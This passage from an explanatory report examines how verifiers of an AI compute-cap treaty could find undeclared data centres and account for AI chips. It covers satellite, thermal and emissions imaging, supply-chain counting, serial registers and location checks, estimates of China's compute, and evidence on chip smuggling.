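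Permits and company documents provide the last check. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the number of buildings, blueprints and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of each building. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. This check depends on local authorities publishing their files. A government running a secret cluster would be unlikely to do so, and foreign analysts would then have to rely on images alone, which give a wider margin of error.

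By early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or about 160 MW each on average. Epoch AI estimates that the database contains 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the share was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The missing share is a poor guide to how many sites satellites would miss, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it also acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many of those below 100 MW are absent. Coverage is also thin in China, where a treaty might need it most. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 then listed, and attributes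 this to the limits of open sources.

### Announcements compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists study tests whether satellite images can correct company announcements. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed that work had begun. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork neared completion only around August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's original opening date was unrealistic in any case, and by April the company expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

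An image of the same place from May 2024, five months before the announcement, is more relevant to a search. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that suggests a data centre.

Work is sometimes already under way at announced sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined all seven US sites of the Stargate programme in April 2026 and found active development at every one. Only Abilene was operating, with about 0.6 gigawatts of the more than 9 planned by 2029.

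The second case in the Federation of American Scientists study is xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image showed a third, about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility announced the same number. The inference worked because the analyst could compare the new substation with a nearby one of known capacity.

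Images also showed that xAI had broken the rules at the site. It had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting large outdoor machines and comparing the total with a permitted number is about the easiest task for an image analyst, and it closely resembles checking a declared site under a compute cap.

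### Thermal images

A photograph of finished buildings reveals little about whether the computers inside are running, but moving fans sometimes show that they are. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses these traces to conclude that one building at a site in Virginia is operating.

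Thermal infrared cameras offer more direct evidence. They measure the heat that surfaces radiate, so they also work at night, but this is only a small part of a cluster's heat. A metal surface at 30°C radiates about 90 watts per square metre more than one at 15°C. If the 38 MW cluster had 1,000 square metres of such surfaces outdoors, they would radiate an extra 90 kilowatts, or about 0.2% of the cluster's heat. The rest leaves mostly in warm air or water vapour. Thermal images are therefore much more reliable for detecting that equipment is running than for estimating how much power it uses.

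No company sold high-resolution thermal images from space until 2023, when the British firm SatVu launched its satellite HotSat-1, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel. SatVu, which sells such images, says this one gives a near-real-time view and distinguishes active from dormant parts of the site by the warmth of their chillers and transformers. The release includes no date for the image and no meter readings to compare with it. HotSat-2 was not launched until 30 March 2026, so the image presumably came from HotSat-1.

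Rockdale is also an easy target. SatVu did not name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, notes that the town is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses about 700 MW, 18 times the power of the larger cluster in the worked example. Even at that size, the warmth of a chiller does not show whether the computers it cools are mining Bitcoin or training a model.

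Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at how temperature changes over time. Chips that run constantly might keep a data centre within a narrow temperature range all day, while an office building warms up in the morning and cools at night. An analyst would need several images a day to see this. SatVu plans a group of satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, as DataCentreNews UK reports, but they are not yet in orbit.

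Drones already take images from much closer than satellites do. In August 2026, a reporter for the news outlet Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the DataOne site in Vineland, New Jersey, a partly finished data centre that is to supply Microsoft. *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* (Simon, 2026) reports that the footage showed at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. The state regulator confirmed that it had issued no permits for the generators and was reviewing no application, but it had not yet decided whether the site complied with the rules. DataOne did not answer questions about the generators and said that it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements.

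The footage showed how many machines were working that day, which a photograph in visible light could not. But the site was already known before the drone flew. Neighbours had complained for months about a constant hum, and the regulator had noticed the generators during an inspection in July. Maintenance logs suggest that the first generators started the previous October, so they may have run for nine months before an official noticed them. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* (2026) describes an earlier thermal flight over the same site, in March, which the data company used to test reports of an opening in late 2025. That flight also started from a known address. Drones and aeroplanes need access to the airspace, which a state can refuse to foreign inspectors.

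### Exhaust gases seen from space

Satellites can also measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from combustion, at large gas-fired sites. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which measures the pollutant over the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, too coarse to show the plant itself. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution from before the plant opened.

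A plume was first detected in December 2025, soon after the turbines had started. From March to August 2026, emissions of nitrogen oxides averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, 19 times the rate that the permit for the finished plant would imply. Most of the turbines were temporary units without the pollution controls that the permit requires.

The method would have missed the plant if it had emitted only the permitted 47 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues calculate that the turbines without controls emitted about 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour of installed capacity. Even with turbines that dirty, the 38 MW site in the worked example would emit only about 35 kilograms an hour, so the method would miss it too. The method suits gigawatt sites with poor pollution control, which are hard to overlook anyway.

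### Searching a whole country

Analysts looking for an undeclared cluster have no address, press release or permit to start from, so the first obstacle is the size of the area they must search. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that commercial satellites photographed millions of square kilometres a day in high resolution, while one analyst could review about 100. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres, so reviewing images of the whole country once would take 96,000 working days, or about a year for 400 analysts. The images would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price in the Federation of American Scientists study. A large intelligence service could afford the analysts and the images, and it could avoid most of the work by starting near power lines and roads.

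Software reduces the labour further. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of program for finding brick kilns, using a new set of more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia. Kilns suit automatic detection because they have a characteristic layout and stand in the open. Data centres vary more between companies and countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, automatic detection of data centres is still mostly conceptual, and even human analysts may not always be able to find large ones from scratch because the buildings may look too generic.

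Planet, a US company with more than 200 satellites, claims to photograph all land on Earth every day, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program*, and private analysts used its images to study Chinese missile silos. For data centres, how often satellites return matters less than one might expect, because most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. A new building site stays visible for a long time, so a few cloudy weeks do little harm, but gaps in coverage become serious in regions that are cloudy for much of the year. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, but the Federation of American Scientists study lists their use on data centres as a subject for future research.

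Images are useful for treaty enforcement mainly because construction takes so long. A search of the whole country every few months could reveal a new site before its chips arrived, and so before a 100-day training run began. Inspectors would lose this early warning if the operator moved into an existing building. xAI set up the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory, so it had no land to clear and no new hall to build. In such cases the first visible change might be new cooling equipment or a larger substation, shortly before the computers start.

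The size of a cluster limits detection from images more firmly than the area to be searched. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outdoor equipment changes as a cluster shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW by the paper's estimate, fits into a building of some 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chiller plants. This combination is unusual. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

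A test of image-recognition software agrees with this analysis. Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that classifies sites as data centres or other buildings. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They stress that the 10 MW limit rests on this single open study. Someone who put in more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published. Taken at face value, the limit divides the worked examples as follows:

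| Run | Hardware and length | Power | Above 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | H100s, 100 days | 38 MW | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP | Newer chips, 100 days | 14 MW | Yes, narrowly |
| 10^26 FLOP | Newer chips, 300 days | 4.6 MW | No |
| 10^24 FLOP | H100s, 100 days | 0.4 MW | No |

Above the limit, the difficulty is ruling out innocent sites. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough for the 38 MW cluster, which would need about 7,600 square metres, roughly the area of a football pitch. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to examine 1,000 false alarms to find one hidden cluster. With sharper images, they could rule out many warehouses and factories because these lack rows of generators and large cooling units.

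Ordinary data centres would remain among the flagged sites, because the software would have correctly identified them as data centres. Pew Research Center found more than 1,500 new data centres in development in the United States alone in February 2026, including planned sites and land held for later use. Searchers could cross off every AI site declared under the treaty. But data centres without AI chips might not have to be declared, and Scher and Thiergart think that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish them from those with AI chips. Someone would have to check them by other means, ideally by visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, already uses satellite images to evaluate what states have declared and to plan its inspections, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

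All the successful detections of data centres involved owners who were not trying to hide them. Companies announced the sites, applied for permits or at least built in plain view, and even the generators in Vineland stood in the open. Someone violating a compute cap would have reason to be more careful, and no published test measures how much that would lower the probability of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with confidence, although it would be difficult at the upper end. The larger worked example, with 29,000 H100s, falls within this range. A treaty could forbid some forms of concealment. Wasil and colleagues point to the START nuclear treaties, in which Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's means of observation.

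### Chips and computation

Images from above do not show the chips in a data centre, even a confirmed one. They are most useful during construction, when analysts may be able to estimate the number of rows of server racks from the exposed foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Once the roof is on, analysts can only infer what is inside.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. This requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually guesses from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes a mix of four Google chip types on this basis and marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The owner of an undeclared cluster may be unknown and the purchases secret. A supply of 38 MW could then run either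 29,000 H100s or newer chips with the computing power of nearly 80,000 H100s. This uncertainty about the chips is larger than the usual error in the power estimate.

Images cannot show what the chips are computing. A cluster training a forbidden model has the same roof, fans and substation as one answering users' questions, and a thermal camera could at most show that both are busy.

### Underground sites

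Satellites have made it much harder to hide military activity above ground, but Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that going underground can still obscure it. The most visible stage of building an underground data centre is the excavation. Digging a spherical cavern 40 metres across produces about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, which expands by roughly half when broken. The builders would therefore have to remove about 50,000 cubic metres, or 5,000 lorry loads of ten cubic metres each. Images could show the spoil heap, the new roads and the tunnel entrance. After completion, searchers could still look for the power supply and the heat outlets, though these need not be close to the cavern.

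Scher and Thiergart propose adding geophysical sensing, which intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction. Seismometers can record blasting and drilling if they are close enough. Radar satellites can measure small ground movements, such as the sinking that sometimes follows tunnelling. Gravimeters measure gravity, which is slightly weaker above a cavity. If the centre of the 40-metre cavern lay 100 metres down, gravity directly above it would be weaker by about one part in 16 million. A good portable instrument can measure that, but natural differences in rock density can have the same effect, and somebody has to carry the instrument to the right place. The difference would be far too small to measure from orbit, several hundred kilometres up.

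Geophysical sensing can therefore help to confirm a suspicion about a particular hill, but it isn't practical for searching a whole country. Finding a cavity also doesn't prove that there is a data centre, because mines, metro lines, hydroelectric plants and military stores all involve digging, most of it legal. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, satellite and aerial images are likely to be most useful together with inspections of suspect sites. This is especially true underground, where only a visit could establish what a tunnel leads to. A data centre in an old mine or an existing bunker is even harder to detect, because the space was dug years before the cap and the owner may only need to install the equipment.

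## Counting AI chips from factory to data centre

Power records and satellite images can lead searchers to a building, but they can't show which chips are inside. Verifiers could also count AI chips as factories make them and trace each one to its owner. The chips in an undeclared cluster would then show up as a gap between the number made and the number accounted for. The smallest gap verifiers could detect depends on how few factories make the chips and how well verifiers can trace the millions already in use.

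### From lithography to sale

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the silicon or add material, and the factory repeats this for dozens of layers. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, which do the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the data. In a step called advanced packaging, another factory mounts the arithmetic dies and the HBM side by side on a densely wired base. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. Assembly firms put the finished chips into servers, which go to cloud companies, dealers and other buyers.

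| Step | Main companies | What a count there would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for the most advanced | How many advanced factories can exist |
| Dies | TSMC; SMIC in China | How many chips of all kinds they could make |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China | An upper limit on chips that use it |
| Packaging | TSMC | The number of finished AI chips |
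| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Where the chips go next |
| Sale | Chip designers and dealers | The first owner |

The best place to count AI chips is the packaging plant. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, but only about 12% of advanced dies. Inspectors who counted wafers would therefore mostly count processors for phones and computers, whereas nearly everything that leaves an advanced packaging line is an AI chip. They could check their count against memory deliveries, since a plant that received eight million HBM stacks for Blackwell chips should have produced about a million of those chips. They would also have to see the rejects, because a factory could otherwise report working chips as defective.

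After packaging, the chips spread to many more places. Even so, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Verifiers could trace most of the stock through these five owners, but the remaining 29% would be enough for about 200 clusters of 29,000 H100s, the size derived earlier for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

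### Chinese production

A separate supply chain is growing in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates about 4%, based on two million Huawei chips, an assumption it considers very aggressive. That share is small in a commercial race, but 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 30 clusters the size of the one in the worked example.

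Huawei's chips are also harder to count by their memory. Epoch AI thinks half of the 2026 output is a variant that is designed for running models rather than training them and uses ordinary memory of the kind found in phones. A count of HBM stacks would miss these chips. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, so counting the memory makers' current deliveries would miss them too.

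Counting dies would require great precision. The newest Huawei chip is about half as fast as an H100 and contains two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each. The larger cluster would need 58,000 of these chips, or 116,000 dies. About 140 such dies fit on a standard wafer, so 1,600 wafers would be enough if half the dies worked. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will have an advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, an estimate it calls conservative. At that rate, the cluster would take up less than one day's production.

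Memory supply limits Huawei's AI chip output more than die supply does. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Inspectors would probably learn most at the memory and packaging plants, but the Chinese government would have to let them in. Without access, foreign verifiers would depend on estimates like Epoch AI's, which draw on company announcements, press reports and chip teardowns.

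### What a count leaves unexplained

Once verifiers know the output, the accounting is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = made − located − verifiably retired

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, about 12 million of the 20 million would date from 2025. Another year of the same growth would add 30 million in 2026, bringing the world stock to roughly 50 million by the end of that year. The 23 million expected from Nvidia alone suggests that this estimate is about right.

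A 1% error in a count of 50 million H100-equivalents leaves 500,000 unaccounted for. That is enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, or four the size of Grok 3's.

| Error in the count | Unexplained H100-equivalents | Clusters for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Clusters for 10^24 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1 | 170 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | None | 17 |

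The count would have to be accurate to 0.06%, or about one chip in 1,700, to rule out a single cluster of the larger kind. Public estimates are far less accurate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a 90% interval from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and it covers only the five largest chip designers. Verifiers with access to the factories' records could count new chips far more accurately, but older chips may have changed hands several times.

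Nuclear inspectors have done the same subtraction for decades. At a plant that processes plutonium, they take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrives, and subtract what leaves and what remains at the end. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, because some sticks to pipes and every measurement of a liquid or powder has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is too large to have come from these sources alone.

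Suppose inspectors want to detect 95% of diversions with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They set the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations of the measurement error, and a diversion must exceed that threshold by another 1.65 to be caught 95% of the time. The smallest diversion they can reliably detect is 3.3 standard deviations. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1% (one standard deviation), that is 264 kilograms, and the IAEA's figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms. With the same relative error in a count of 50 million H100-equivalents, inspectors could reliably detect only diversions of at least 1.65 million, or 57 clusters.

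Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors could count them, as they do sealed fuel assemblies. Errors in a chip count would come from the records. Two countries' official figures for the same trade can differ greatly. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

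Chips on their way to a data centre are another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only about 16 million were in operation, because it assumes that installation takes a quarter of a year. The 4 million not yet in operation would fill nearly 140 of the larger clusters. Some shipments wait much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) says that Reuters found about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this stockpile would be enough for 20 of these clusters.

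Chip retirement will matter more as the stock ages. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so most of the 30 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 should go out of use between 2029 and 2032. If owners couldn't prove what had happened to 1% of them, another 300,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. A treaty could require owners to hand in old chips or destroy them in front of an inspector. Owners are unlikely to have proof of disposal for chips they scrapped before the treaty, because they gain little from keeping it.

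### Following individual chips

A register of serial numbers would let verifiers trace individual chips rather than only count totals. The designer would register each chip when it leaves the packaging plant, and every later owner would report its sale, move or destruction. The register would show who last accepted responsibility for a chip, but only a physical or electronic check could confirm that the chip is still at its reported location.

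| Measure | What it proves | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Who last reported having the chip | Yes, if the owner reports it |
| Inspection | The chip was present on that day | Yes, at known sites |
| Cameras and seals | Nobody removed it between visits | Yes, at known sites |
| Signal delay | A device holding the chip's secret key is within a certain distance | Only with a suitable key or an added processor |

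Inspections and cameras need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are.

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of reading every serial number. If somebody had moved 29,000 of 50 million registered H100s into a secret cluster, 0.058% of the registry entries would be false. A random sample of about 5,200 entries would then have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. But if 1% of all entries contained innocent mistakes, the same sample would also contain about 52 of those, and inspectors would have to investigate each one to find the few errors that hid diverted chips. Sampling the registry also can't reveal chips that nobody registered.

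Measuring signal delay could replace some visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre, and use 1,500 kilometres. Under this limit, slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but no equipment can make it seem closer, because signals can't travel faster than light.

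This check can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not in the right building. It could tell Singapore from Beijing, for example, but could hardly tell Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since any device with a copy could answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and think chips will probably need better protection against tampering. A chip that is switched off cannot answer, so the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it went.

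US politicians and companies have taken up location checks as a tool against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export and oblige exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from signal delay. The software was optional for customers and was to work first on Blackwell chips.

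None of these would provide the checks that a compute cap needs. The bill covers US exports, so it would not apply to chips that stay in the United States or chips that Huawei makes. A violator would not install optional software. A state may also object to foreign tracking on principle. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip designed for China, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Under a treaty, both sides would have to trust the hardware and whoever held the keys.

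### Chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because they doubt that searchers can reliably find the data centres that matter. A state with 100,000 H100s could split them among 20 sites of 5,000 each, and they think it could probably hide every site. The purpose of tracking would be to keep the state from getting the chips.

Scher and Thiergart next argue that chips are closer than data centres to what a treaty would regulate. Most data centres are irrelevant to a compute cap, and some run classified government networks that no state wants inspectors to visit. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has fallen as AI has grown, so a search for large data centres now wastes less effort. But an inspector who entered one would still be looking for AI chips, so it might be simpler to track the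 chips from the start.

The last argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, by one cited count, while hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to matter. It is therefore much easier to station inspectors at the factories, at least in countries that admit them.

The main difficulty for this plan is the 50 million H100-equivalents that already exist, which tracking new production would not cover. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these chips would soon be a small share of the total, but a treaty that restrained AI would probably slow sales, so the untracked chips would remain a large share for years. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore start by locating existing chips, and Scher and colleagues propose doing this with sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Several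 of these are ways of finding data centres, so although a chip count can limit how many clusters could be hidden in future, verifiers would still need those older methods to establish its starting point.

The narrow supply chain is less helpful for counting chips when a state makes its own, because the state could divert them before they enter any register. Inspectors in the factories could reduce that risk, but they would have to know about every factory. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own factories, separate from SMIC's. A chip factory is large and takes years to equip, so it may be easier to find than the clusters that would use its chips.

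Consumer chips could also go uncounted. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so 140,000 cards could in theory replace the 29,000 H100s, though their smaller memory and slower connections would raise that number. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice anyone pooling so many cards, and they warn that monitoring such hardware could intrude on the privacy of ordinary owners. Leaving gaming cards out of the register therefore seems reasonable under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it is riskier at 10^24, where about 1,400 cards would be enough.

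Even if a perfect count showed that 29,000 chips were missing, verifiers would know only that somebody might be breaking the cap. They would still have to find the chips to prove it or stop the run. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres too, so they disagree with those who would start from sites mainly about whether to prioritise chips or sites. The better priority depends on the country. Chip tracking should work well where nearly all chips come from abroad and arrive after the register opens. China is the hardest case because it has its own factories and an old stock of chips that nobody has counted.

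### How many chips China has

Two analysts independently estimated China's computing power for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one added up the chips that China could have obtained and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of the computing power | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
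| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The other analyst worked backwards from demand in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and also reached 2.8 million. Serving Chinese users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously, by this estimate. Since chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, that implies 431,000 of them. Training adds about 128,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, because many are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve:

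558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The result would be 1.9 million if 30% of the chips were at work and 5.6 million if 10% were. The analyst chose these percentages from conversations and other people's estimates, not from measurements. The two totals also seem to cover different sets of chips. The first includes more than a million H100-equivalents outside China, and falls to 1.8 million without them, while the second is meant to represent chips that China has bought.

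In 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10^21 operations a second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares this figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The comparison is weak evidence of hidden chips, because China has stopped submitting its best machines and the ranking measures performance in a more demanding number format.

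Converting the ministry's figure into H100-equivalents also depends on the number format. The figure equals about 1.9 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, which is close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside the country, but only 950,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. A treaty declaration would have to list chips by model and serial number to avoid this ambiguity.

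Other estimates differ in what they count. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips used abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes about 10% of the computing power sold worldwide since 2022 to China, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China's share of the number of chips is higher, at about 18%, because many of them are slower models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

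New export rules could change the total faster than analysts can refine their estimates of it. The Institute for Progress estimates that one US rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips to China, most of them H200s. Sellers would have records of those sales. ChinaTalk bases its estimate of legal purchases on such records, and its analyst trusts that estimate most. Even so, the range is 175,000 H100-equivalents wide, enough for six of the larger clusters.

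## What chip smuggling shows about undetected diversion

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken chips there anyway. This smuggling is the closest real test of whether large numbers of AI chips can move undetected. Export controls restrict where chips go, while a compute cap would restrict how many anyone may hold. Enforcing either one requires investigators to notice that chips have left permitted channels and find out who has them.

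### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock at that time and would fill 22 clusters of 29,000 H100s. Indictments and press investigations provide direct evidence for nearly 300,000, though most of these allegations have not been proved in court. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which is generally legal.

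Epoch AI calculates the total in two ways. One starts from known cases of diversion:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling ever exposed

The list of cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for nearly 90% of it. Servers from the manufacturer Super Micro make up 141,000, and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up 111,000. The model assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and that reports are about 80% accurate. Using the midpoints of these ranges leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, which the model divides by the share of smuggling that journalists or authorities have exposed. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%.

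| Share exposed | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full model repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input and gives a similar spread, from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. The exposed share therefore affects the result more than any other assumption, and nobody has measured it. To estimate it, Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching repeat offenders also exposes their earlier deals.

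The other calculation starts from the black market inside China, where reporters have interviewed dealers and seen contracts. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by each dealer's yearly sales, which could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the one based on known cases.

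The dealer figures offer a rough check on the exposed share. If 700,000 is right, the 150,000 from known cases would be 21% of the total, close to the assumed 25%. But given the range around 700,000, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is not an independent check, because it builds on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security that inspired Epoch AI's dealer calculation.

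Without Super Micro and Megaspeed, the known cases would total about 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the median estimate. Most of what outsiders know about the scale of smuggling thus comes from two investigations. The list contains no case between 10,000 and 50,000 chips, the range that includes the larger cluster in the worked example. Schemes of that size may be rare, or they may not have become known.

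### Trade and procurement records

Public records reveal far fewer smuggled chips than investigators with legal powers have found. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, describes three routes into China, based on searches of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

The first is direct purchase by universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the chips were often part of large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. In one contract, a state-owned institute obtained four A100s, a model restricted since 2022, for a communications management platform.

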